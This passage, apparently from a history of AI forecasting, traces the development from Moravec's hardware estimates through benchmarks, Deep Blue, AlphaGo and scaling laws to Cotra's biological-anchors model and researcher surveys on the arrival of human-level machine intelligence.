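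Memory fell much further behind. Moravec thought a brain-like machine would need 100 million megabytes, and he expected memory and speed to keep growing together. The card has 24,000 megabytes, about one four-thousandth of Moravec's figure.

The forecasts of ability are harder to score. When Blue Gene reached Moravec's estimate in 2005, nobody had a program that could make it converse like a person, so speed alone was not enough. Neural networks that could converse on most subjects became widely available in the early 2020s, about when cheap hardware reached 10^14. The timing gives Moravec only limited support, because companies trained those networks on thousands of expensive processors. He had foreseen that large computers would do the training and cheap machines would run copies, but his estimate covered only the power needed to run a mind. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra also estimated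 the computation needed to train one.

No machine had met the HLMI definition by October 2026, but the dates of 2029 and 2030 had not yet passed. In Moravec's plan, useful robots would come first and reasoning would be built on their perception and movement, but language models were writing essays and programs while most household robots were still vacuum cleaners.

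## From judging methods to measuring performance on problems

Until the 1980s, most people who predicted when general AI would arrive also defended a particular method of building it. Between the mid-1980s and about 2010, researchers increasingly set a problem, accepted any method and compared the scores. Forecasters could then ask when machines would solve the problem without first deciding which method would work.

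The shift to measuring performance was a matter of degree. Turing's imitation game was already open to any method, and so was chess, which Simon and Newell had expected a computer to master by 1967. But the field then had no routine way to score rival methods on the same problem.

### Disputes over method

In his 1982 history, Newell listed more than thirty oppositions that had divided researchers, including symbols against numbers, search against knowledge and performance against learning. He thought they were almost always vague and that discussion seldom made them clearer. Rogers Hall and Dennis Kibler, in *Differing Methodological Perspectives in Artificial Intelligence Research* (1985), traced much of the field's confusion to differences in researchers' goals. A researcher who wanted to explain human thought and one who wanted a useful program could disagree about whether the same result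 was progress. Hall and Kibler asked authors to state their perspective openly, but did not argue for one over the others.

Funders could not judge the work either. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) cites a history of DARPA's computing programme in which managers lacked the expertise to assess what they paid for, so at meetings they watched whether a speaker seemed confident or nervous. Researchers' own schedules were unreliable too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) recounts that in 1966 Minsky and Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Reliable recognition of everyday objects took more than four decades.

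### The common-task method

Speech recognition had an especially bad name. In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who had pressed Minsky for a date in 1961, compared its attraction for funders to that of schemes for turning water into petrol. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget for the subject, proposed a competition. The team with the most accurate program would win the grant, and every team would have to share its methods. This became the common-task method, and people now call such a test a benchmark. It works like this:

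1. The organisers define a task, such as turning recorded sentences into text.
2. They collect examples with correct answers. They publish some as training data and keep the rest hidden as a test set.
3. Each team builds a program by any method it likes.
4. The organisers run the programs on the test set and score them with an agreed formula.
5. They publish a ranking, and the teams explain what they did.

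The usual formula for speech is the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words spoken

Suppose somebody says "show all the ships near Hawaii" and the program writes "show tall ships near a Hawaii". It has replaced "all" with "tall", left out "the" and added "a", so its error rate is 3 ÷ 6, or 50%. Leaving "not" out of an order would raise the error rate no more than leaving out "the".

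The test set has to stay hidden because a program could store every training example and still fail on new ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together make a test score a good estimate of performance on new examples. The test data must have played no part in building the program, must be drawn independently from the same source as the new examples, and must contain enough examples. If a program gets 5% of 1,000 test items wrong, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.7 percentage points, so its long-run error rate is probably between 3.6% and 6.4%. With 100 items, the range would be roughly 1% to 9%.

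Some parts of this approach, such as sharing data, predated DARPA's use of it. Sears then made funding depend on the score. Bill Highleyman had set out many of the principles in a 1959 thesis on handwritten characters and mailed his data to other researchers. Campolo (2025), in *State-of-the-Art*, follows the linguist Mark Liberman in dating the conventions to the 1970s. But Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that benchmarks lay dormant in that decade and became popular in the late 1980s.

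### Rules against statistics

DARPA held its first contest in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered a symbolic system with hand-written rules, and the company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, which treats the words as an unseen sequence that produced the sounds. The model learns from recordings which sounds each word tends to produce, and from text which words tend to follow which. It then chooses the word sequence with the highest combined probability. "Two ships" and "too ships" sound the same, but if "ships" follows "two" a hundred times as often as it follows "too", the model writes "two".

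The statistical system won narrowly. With only two entries, the result was weak evidence about the two approaches, but five more teams joined the next year and the statistical system won clearly. John Makhoul, who worked on it, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering".

The result also mattered for forecasts. In 1977 the linguist Yorick Wilks had observed that almost all AI programs for language relied heavily on knowledge. Anyone who thought this necessary would have expected good speech recognition to wait for a project like Cyc. IBM's researchers instead trained a statistical model on text that included 100 million words of legal documents, which the company had transcribed for its defense in an antitrust case. By 1984 the model could transcribe sentences from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although each sentence took a mainframe all night. Cyc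 had still not learned to read by the end of the 1990s, when, according to *Between the Booms*, ordinary home computers could take usable dictation.

### How benchmarks changed the argument

One speech researcher complained that being graded was like going back to first grade. Liberman found that researchers soon began scoring their own programs as often as they could, and he called the cycle of training and testing addictive. Campolo argues that rankings calmed the field's quarrels because people could compete on scores without settling their theoretical disagreements.

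The practice spread to translation, information retrieval and vision. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put many data sets online in the UCI repository so anyone could compare learning algorithms on them. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, was the basis of an annual contest from 2010 to 2017 in which entrants had to sort images into 1,000 categories.

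A neural network won the 2012 contest by about ten percentage points. *Neurons Spike Back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) includes a vision researcher's account of the announcement. The researcher remembered that experts asked how the network coped when an object moved within the image, and that the student presenting it did not understand the question. By the researcher's account, the result made about ten years of careful work on other methods nearly worthless, whether or not the student could explain why. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), Andrew Gordon Wilson says that without benchmarks the field might have taken many more years to accept deep learning, because of the stigma attached to it.

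Benchmarks favoured accurate methods, though, and usually gave no credit to those that were easy to explain or needed little data. Koch and Peterson analysed 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 and found that work on neural networks rose sharply after 2012 while work on rival methods stayed flat. They argue that benchmarks encouraged this, because the safest way to publish was to make a small improvement to the leading program. Their related study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that deep learning strengthened benchmarking in turn, since reviewers can't easily judge an opaque network except by its score. Some of the shift may have happened simply because neural networks worked better, and publication counts cannot separate this effect from that of benchmarks.

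Cardon and colleagues date the change earlier, to the mid-1990s, when connectionism overtook symbolic AI in their citation data. But they compared only those two approaches, and their search terms left out support vector machines, a statistical method that many researchers preferred to neural networks around 2000, so their data are better evidence of symbolic AI's decline than of deep learning's rise.

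### Deep Blue

Chess players have numerical ratings based on their results, so forecasters could track programs' progress without a benchmark. In his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, Ray Kurzweil extrapolated from decades of ratings and expected a computer to beat the world champion by about 1998. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in May 1997, close to Kurzweil's date. Simon had almost no ratings to extrapolate from, and his forecast was thirty years too early.

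Deep Blue relied on a search method called alpha-beta. The program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the resulting positions and assumes each player will choose their best move. It can skip many of these positions. Suppose move A leaves the program slightly ahead after the opponent's best reply. If the first reply it examines to move B wins the opponent a bishop with nothing in return, it can discard B without checking the others, because the opponent could choose that reply.

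A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead for each player means considering 35^12 positions, or about 3.4 × 10^18. At Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second, checking them all would take more than 500 years. If the program always examined the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning would reduce this to about 3.7 billion positions, which would take about 18 seconds. Real searches fall between these extremes. IBM's team also built special chips to generate moves and score positions, and grandmasters helped adjust the scoring.

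Almost none of this was useful outside chess. The scoring depended on chess pieces and positions, and Deep Blue could not have played draughts without a redesign. The search method was general, but it did badly at Go, where a typical position has around 250 legal moves and there is no simple way to score the position. In 1998 the computer scientist Martin Müller, a strong amateur, gave one of the best Go programs a 29-stone head start and still won.

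This result contradicted a prediction in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), where the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might prefer to talk about poetry. After Deep Blue won one game against Kasparov in 1996, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. McCarthy, who had hoped chess would serve AI as fruit flies had served genetics, complained in 1997 that researchers had behaved like geneticists who bred flies for racing.

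A milestone forecast therefore gives a date for solving a problem and implies that the solution will be a step towards general AI. Kurzweil could check the date against chess ratings, but he could not use them to test whether chess required general intelligence. The belief that it did was based on people, who play chess well by using abilities they also need for other tasks.

A forecast can also depend on an assumed method when the question doesn't mention one. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that a computer might need a hundred years or longer to beat people at Go. That was a reasonable guess if programs had to rely on Deep Blue's kind of search. AlphaGo, which combined search with neural networks, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, 19 years later.

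### Why solved problems stop counting

Many AI researchers complain of the AI effect, in which people no longer regard a problem as a test of intelligence once a machine has solved it. In about 1970, the computer scientist Larry Tesler defined intelligence as whatever machines haven't done yet. Newell noticed the same habit among sceptics, who denied in the 1940s that machines could have purposes and in the 1950s that they could have intelligence. Once programs solved problems in the 1960s, some said that machines could never really learn.

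The complaint is fair when sceptics change a test only because a machine has passed it. Hofstadter, however, had said what he expected a champion chess program to be like, and he concluded that chess was a poor test because Deep Blue was nothing like that. A revision is legitimate when the critic can point to something the solution lacks, such as the ability to play another game.

Some successes were not counted as AI, for reasons that had little to do with intelligence. ARPA classed speech recognition as AI in the 1970s, but IBM did not class its own speech work that way. After the slump in expert systems, researchers often called neural networks machine learning because the term "artificial intelligence" had become embarrassing. A forecaster who counted only what people called AI would have missed much of the field's progress.

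### Jobs, AGI and a formal definition

By the early 2000s, some researchers thought AI had become too narrow. In *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* (2005), Nils Nilsson proposed replacing Turing's test with an employment test. Machines would pass by doing the jobs people are paid to do, and progress would be measured by the share of those jobs they could do acceptably. Nilsson knew that engineers might raise this share by writing a separate program for each job, as they had for chess. He urged them to build general systems that could learn a job through teaching and experience, but his test would count jobs done by either kind of system.

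Other researchers revived the general goal under a new name. The physicist Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but few people noticed. He meant systems that rival the human brain and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. In about 2002 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, independently suggested the phrase to Ben Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published *Artificial General Intelligence* in 2007, and an annual conference began in 2008. The name distinguished the goal from programs such as Deep Blue, but it left unclear how many abilities a system needed to qualify.

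Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to make the idea exact in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as a sum:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any computable setting that gives rewards. The sum covers all such environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simpler environments count for more.

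With just three environments, of lengths 3, 4 and 10 bits, the weights are 1/8, 1/16 and 1/1,024. A specialist that performs perfectly in the most complex environment and earns nothing in the others scores about 0.001. An agent that earns half the possible reward in all three scores about 0.094. The formula thus rewards the breadth that Deep Blue lacked, whether the agent uses symbols or a neural network.

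But nobody can calculate the score, because no program can find K for every environment. The measure therefore gave forecasters a definition of the goal but no trend in scores to extrapolate. The value of K also depends on the programming language used to describe the environments. In 2015 Hutter and Jan Leike showed that the choice of language can change which agents are rated as intelligent, and they called the measure subjective.

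People who gave dates used lists of tasks instead. In 2011 and 2012 the blogger Alexander Kruel asked experts when AI would be roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Legg gave a 50% chance by 2028. Nilsson substituted his employment test and gave a 50% chance that machines would do about 80% of jobs at least as well as people by 2050. Some of the 22-year difference may come from the targets, since Kruel's question covered four fields and Nilsson's covered most of the economy.

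Surveys made the same shift. Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel asked 21 people at the 2009 AGI conference about four milestones: passing the Turing test, doing third-grade schoolwork, producing Nobel-quality science and exceeding human ability. Respondents disagreed about the order of the first three. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine capable of passing the test would have to hide how sophisticated it was. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 defined HLMI by the ability to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person, which is a lower bar than "every task" in the definition Grace and colleagues used.

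### What a list of problems leaves open

A list of problems lets people who disagree about methods forecast the same event. A symbolic AI researcher and a connectionist can each give a date for a machine passing a school examination, and anyone can later see who was closer. But the date for general AI then depends on which problems are on the list and how many of them a machine has to solve.

Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master five tasks, one each in 2028, 2031, 2035, 2042 and 2060. If general AI means mastering most of the tasks, it arrives in 2035. If it means mastering four, it arrives in 2042, and if it means all five, in 2060. Dropping the hardest task would bring the date for mastering all of them 18 years earlier, even though the forecaster's beliefs about technology haven't changed.

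A forecaster can estimate when each task will be solved without choosing a method, but the chance of solving them all also depends on how far one method will carry over to the rest. Suppose there are ten tasks, each with a 90% chance of being solved by 2040. If each needs its own invention, as chess did, and the outcomes are independent, the chance of solving all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. If one general method will either solve them all or fail at them all, the chance is 90%.

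Freiesleben and Zezulka make a similar point by comparing benchmarks to psychological tests, in which a few puzzles stand for a wider ability. A score on one set of photographs supports a claim about similar photographs, but a conclusion about image recognition in general, or about intelligence, requires further evidence that the test represents that broader ability.

Benchmarks also stop being useful as programs approach a perfect score. Programs now read about 99.87% of the digits correctly in MNIST, a set of handwritten numbers that Bell Labs released in the 1990s, so it can no longer measure improvement. Campolo notes that researchers respond by designing harder tests, which let them keep ranking programs but don't set a final goal. A forecaster can extend the trend on any one of these tests to 100%, but the trend does not show whether a system that reaches that score will be generally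 intelligent or, like Deep Blue, good at only one task.

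## Deep learning and forecasts from training compute, 2012 to 2022

Moravec had estimated the computing power needed to run a mind and assumed that the software would follow. Deep learning let forecasters also estimate the resources needed to create the software, because training turns data and computation into a working program. But they first needed evidence that neural networks kept improving with more of both.

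### AlexNet and AlphaGo

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Each program made five guesses about a photograph, and the organisers counted an error if none was right. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, while the runner-up's was 26.2%. AlexNet's main methods dated from the 1980s. It learned by backpropagation and, like Bell Labs' postcode reader, applied the same small filters across the whole image. A few newer techniques helped, but the biggest changes were in scale. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

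In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. Deep Blue's kind of search had failed at Go, but AlphaGo used two neural networks to limit its search to promising lines. One had learned from human games to suggest a few plausible moves, and the other estimated who was winning. DeepMind improved the networks by having the program play against itself.

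AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, sooner than most people had expected. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the strongest earlier Go programs, told *Wired* in 2014 that it might take ten years, though he disliked making predictions. In *Superintelligence*, published the same year, Bostrom noted that programs were gaining about one rank a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade at that rate. Lee expected to win the match 5–0 or 4–1. The ten-year estimates were sensible extrapolations, but the trend came from programs that did not use deep networks.

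People drew different conclusions about general AI from AlphaGo. In January 2016, after it had beaten the European Go champion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote that the win was a sign that the time left before general AI might be short, though Deep Blue's chess victory had not been. He gave no date. Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI research, said that big breakthroughs were still needed because machines could not yet learn about the world mainly by observing it, as people and animals do. In both 2011 and 2023, Shane Legg of DeepMind gave general AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028.

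Surveys don't show forecasts moving earlier either. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. When Grace and colleagues first surveyed AI researchers a few years later, shortly after the Lee match, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061. The two surveys asked different people, and Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI was easier to meet, so the figures don't show that opinion moved later. But they also don't support the idea that AlexNet and AlphaGo had made the field as a whole more optimistic.

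### What ten times more compute buys

Two victories were not enough to extrapolate from. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, measured how performance depended on scale. They trained language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. They found that the loss followed a power law:

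L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05

L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant fitted to the data. The formula assumes that developers divide the compute well between a larger model and more text. Similar laws held for the number of parameters (the network's adjustable numbers, mostly weights) and the amount of text, with exponents of about 0.08 and 0.1.

Multiplying the compute by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. A loss of 3.0 falls to about 2.67, and the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token, e^(−L), rises from 5.0% to 6.9%. This gain is modest, and halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. But the gains were regular, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude, so a company could estimate the loss of a large model before paying to train it.

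Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on size. With ten times as much, a builder should make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind revised this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They found that size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. Their fitted formula was:

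L = 1.69 + 406 ÷ N^0.34 + 411 ÷ D^0.28

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The first term is the loss that would remain even with unlimited size and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, so by this formula its limited size added 0.05 to the loss and its limited data added 0.25. To test the result, DeepMind used about the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For Chinchilla, the two terms were 0.08 and 0.16, and it beat Gopher on most tests.

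Neither formula gives a date for general AI. A forecaster can estimate how much compute companies will be able to afford in 2035 and calculate the resulting loss, but also needs to know how low the loss must be before a model can do a scientist's job. No experiment had measured that threshold, and it was uncertain whether any achievable loss would be low enough.

### The bitter lesson and the scaling hypothesis

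In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning from rewards), argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that make use of more computation had worked best. Researchers in chess, Go, speech and vision had repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs. That knowledge helped at first, but search and learning on faster computers eventually did better. He wanted researchers to build methods that can discover things instead of building in what people have already discovered.

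If Sutton is right, the remaining work on general AI does not include projects like Cyc, whose facts were entered by hand. But his lesson does not imply that existing learning methods are sufficient, and he gave no date for general AI. Rodney Brooks replied that people still supplied much of the ingenuity. For example, they had designed image networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture, so the networks did not have to learn this from data.

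In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, the essayist Gwern Branwen made the stronger claim that once researchers have an architecture that works at any size, more sophisticated abilities will emerge as they train larger networks on more data. A language model first reduces its loss by learning common words and then grammar. After that, the easiest way to reduce it further is to learn the facts and reasoning needed to predict some of the next words. On this view, nearly all the remaining work is scaling up networks and data. The argument explains why a small fall in loss could bring a large gain in ability, but it doesn't show how much compute general AI would need.

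### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate this amount from biology. When she announced *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra, 2020), she warned that many of the numbers were still changing and asked people not to share the main graphs on social media. Her target was transformative AI, software with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution, which she interpreted as raising economic growth from 2–3% a year to 20–30%. The model estimates when somebody could afford to train such a system, excluding the time needed to build and deploy it.

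Cotra started with an estimate that the brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, ten times Moravec's figure. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 32, which gives 10^24 operations for a lifetime of learning. This was only about three times the compute used to train GPT-3. Cotra thought the lifetime figure was too low, partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts, and raised it to 10^28.

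She used several such comparisons, which she called anchors. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* (2022) gives their medians and weights:

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Operations, with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-like network; feedback within 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes; feedback over years | 10^33 | 10% |
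| Medium horizon | A brain-like network; feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | A brain-like network; feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | Even more would be necessary | No estimate | 10% |

For the three horizon anchors, the calculation is:

training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds of experience per lesson × number of lessons

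The effective horizon is the number of seconds of experience per lesson, or how much experience is needed to tell whether a change to a network's weights improved its performance. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback in about a second, but feedback for one that runs a company may take months. A network that performs 10^16 operations per second of experience, needs 32 seconds per lesson and learns from 3 × 10^14 lessons would take about 10^32 operations to train. Cotra estimated the number of lessons from scaling laws and considered the horizon the largest source of uncertainty.

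For the evolution anchor, she assumed an average of 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the nervous system of a tiny worm.

### From operations to years

To turn these amounts into dates, Cotra projected three trends. The compute needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years. She expected spending on the largest training run to be about $1 billion in 2025 and then to double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest country's economic output.

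Cotra's medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34 operations. She assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, so the training run would have cost $3 × 10^17, several thousand times the world's annual output. By 2045, falling hardware prices and better algorithms would each have halved the cost about ten times, reducing it by a factor of 2^20 to roughly $300 billion. Spending that doubled every two years from $1 billion in 2025 would reach $1 trillion by then, but she capped it at 1% of American GDP. The American economy was about $21 trillion in 2020 and would probably exceed $30 trillion by 2045, which would put the cap above $300 billion and make the run affordable in about that year.

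Cotra calculated such dates across each anchor's full range and combined them using the weights. The resulting curve gives about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. It reaches 50% in 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She thought the curve was too high for early dates, because regulation or another bottleneck could cause delays, and too low for late dates, because researchers would have time to find other approaches.

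Some of the inputs assume that deep learning is sufficient, and others would hold even if it were not:

| Input | Does it assume that deep learning is enough? |
|---|---|
| Horizon and genome anchors, 75% of the weight | Yes. They apply the scaling laws of existing networks to much larger ones. |
| Lifetime and evolution anchors, 15% | Mostly. Biology supplies the amount, but a training run has to put it to equally good use. |
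| Algorithmic progress | Mostly. The trend measures improvements to existing methods. |
| Price of compute | No. |
| Spending | Partly. Investors might stop paying if larger networks disappointed them. |

In her 2022 update, Cotra gave an 80% chance that a large but not astronomical training run with 2020 methods would work. This roughly corresponds to setting p, the probability that the current approach suffices, to 0.8. But her model has almost no F2, the forecast for the case in which it does not suffice, and gives no date for the 10% assigned to "none of these". The curve flattens below 80% because the model leaves out other routes, not because Cotra thought that nobody would find one.

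### Cotra's 2022 revision

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. She had given a 15% chance by 2036 and now gave 35%. Her reasons included:

- **A lower bar.** She had pictured a system able to do nearly everything a remote scientist does. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up the rest. If AI developers need ten years to build an artificial scientist and machines make them ten times as fast, they need only one.
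- **Shorter horizons.** She had expected the first transformative systems to need to learn new skills as efficiently as people. Programs that automate coding may not need this, and they can get quick feedback. She also gave significant weight to the possibility that a brain-sized language model would be enough.
- **Cheaper compute.** Her 2020 price was almost ten times too high. Under her trends for prices and algorithms, the cost of a given run halves every 15 months, so this correction alone brings a date forward by about four years if spending stays the same.
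- **Faster progress.** Deep learning had continued to improve with scale, which she had mostly expected. But scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters predicted.

One change that pushed Cotra's forecast later came from DeepMind's work on Chinchilla. Cotra had assumed that the data needed for training grows with N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, but revised this to N after the new result. Her model bases the network's size on the brain, so needing more data per parameter raises the estimate of training compute. In the discussion under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, a reader objected that a more efficient way to train models can't delay general AI, since anyone may still use the old way. That objection is sound if the goal is to reach a particular loss, but not if the network's size is fixed, as it is in Cotra's model.

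Cotra also described social pressures on her estimate. She had a reason to revise it slowly, because large changes could make her earlier work look unreasonable. But most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and almost never that they were too early.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that the brain's computation is almost useless for predicting when AI will arrive. He pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody concludes that general AI became possible when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Two systems can do the same job so differently that the resources one uses don't indicate what the other needs. In his view, the relevant quantity is the compute the best known method needs, and a new method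 can change it at any time.

He also thought researchers would look for such methods. If deep learning was not going to succeed until the 2050s, he argued, somebody would probably find something better before then, so Cotra's median was too late. The blogger Scott Alexander, in a review of the debate archived as *Bio Anchors*, reported that Yudkowsky reluctantly offered a biological comparison between evolution, which finds good designs by blind chance, and a child, who learns as much as possible from experience. Yudkowsky expected new paradigms to make AI less like evolution and more like the child, reducing the compute it needs.

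Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's anchors in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) while conceding that the method relied on many uncertain estimates. He valued it more for setting bounds than for picking a year. He thought networks comparable in size to the brain would probably appear within a decade or so, and that even the largest amounts of training compute in Cotra's report would probably become affordable this century. He argued that a better way of building AI would only make it arrive sooner.

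This is a good answer to Yudkowsky on the latest plausible date, but it does not justify 2050 as the middle of the distribution. It also fails if computers stop getting cheaper, or if existing methods could not produce general AI with any affordable amount of compute. The blogger Nostalgebraist raised the first problem, arguing that the whole model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips, would continue.

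A reader of *Draft report on AI timelines* defended the model differently, comparing it to a climate model whose inputs anyone can change. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the compute requirement and enter a trend for data collection. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, changed the inputs in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) and concluded that 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. This flexibility makes disagreements explicit, but it also means that the date depends mostly on the inputs rather than the model's structure.

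### What happened to the inputs

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander revisited the forecast using John Crox's 2025 comparison of its inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had been fairly accurate about spending and the price of compute. Her largest error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which she expected to make each operation about 1.3 times as effective every year. Epoch's estimate was 3 times. Physical compute also grew faster than she expected. By these estimates, effective compute grew 10.7 times a year, rather than the 3.6 times she had forecast.

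Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two or three years because researchers can improve faster on a narrow benchmark than on general ability. Alexander reports that later research found efficiency rising much faster on hard frontier tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet. Even a 16-month halving time would have been too long, since tripling efficiency every year halves the compute needed about every eight months.

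This changes the date considerably. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, so the medium-horizon anchor requires 10^11 times as many. If effective compute grows by a constant factor of 3.6 a year, it reaches that level in 20 years, around 2040. If the factor is 10.7, it takes 11 years, until about 2031. Cotra's own date is later than 2040 because she expected growth to slow. For a fuller calculation, Crox used Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which adds the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Davidson's median was 2043, and with Epoch's figures it became 2030.

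Alexander thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect an earlier date than Cotra's, but that the reason he gave has not been borne out. Yudkowsky had argued that deep learning would either succeed sooner or be replaced by something else. By early 2026 nothing had replaced it. Alexander considers the extra computation that newer models use while answering a noticeable change but not a new paradigm.

Better data corrected estimates of how fast compute grows, but it does not confirm the anchors, because nobody has observed how much compute transformative AI needs. At Epoch's growth rate, effective compute would have passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 in about 2024 or 2025, and by October 2026 economic growth had not accelerated tenfold. This is some evidence against the lifetime anchor, although Cotra gave it only 5% of the weight and a trained system could take years to affect the economy.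 Effective compute has not yet reached the medium- and long-horizon anchors, and the corrected trend gives a date near 2030 only if the medium-horizon anchor or one of the lower anchors is about right.

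## How language models changed surveys and individual estimates

OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. By the summer of 2022, Cotra had already brought her median forecast forward by ten years. In surveys, AI researchers' collective forecast barely changed until after ChatGPT's release. The date by which they gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year.

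### Six surveys

| Asked in | Respondents | What machines must do | 50% year | 50% year, full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21 people at a conference on AGI | Exceed human ability | 2045 | Not asked |
| 2012–2013 | 170 people in four groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040 | Not asked |
| 2016 | 352 authors at two machine learning conferences | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 | 2136 |
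| 2022 | 738 authors at the same two conferences | HLMI | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 authors from six venues | HLMI | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 authors from six venues | HLMI | 2042 | 2098 |

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) summarises the first three surveys. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the last four with collaborators. It published the December 2024 results only in September 2026, and the figures here come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

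Only the last four surveys asked the same questions, so only their dates are comparable. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by only one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, even though GPT-3 came out during that time.

The 50% year in the AI Impacts surveys comes from averaging all respondents' probability curves, so it is not a typical respondent's answer. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) points out that fitting the curves and averaging them both require judgement. Because of the averaging, people who think an event almost impossible can delay the date a great deal. Suppose two-thirds of respondents expect a median wait of 30 years, with the same chance of arrival every year, and the other third give the event practically no chance. The average reaches 50% only when the first group reaches 75%, which takes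 60 years.

### The move between 2022 and 2023

The 2022 survey closed in early August, about four months before ChatGPT appeared, and the next one ran in October 2023. Between the two surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047 and the date for full automation of labour from 2164 to 2116. The second date moved by more years, but both waits shrank by roughly a third, from about 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

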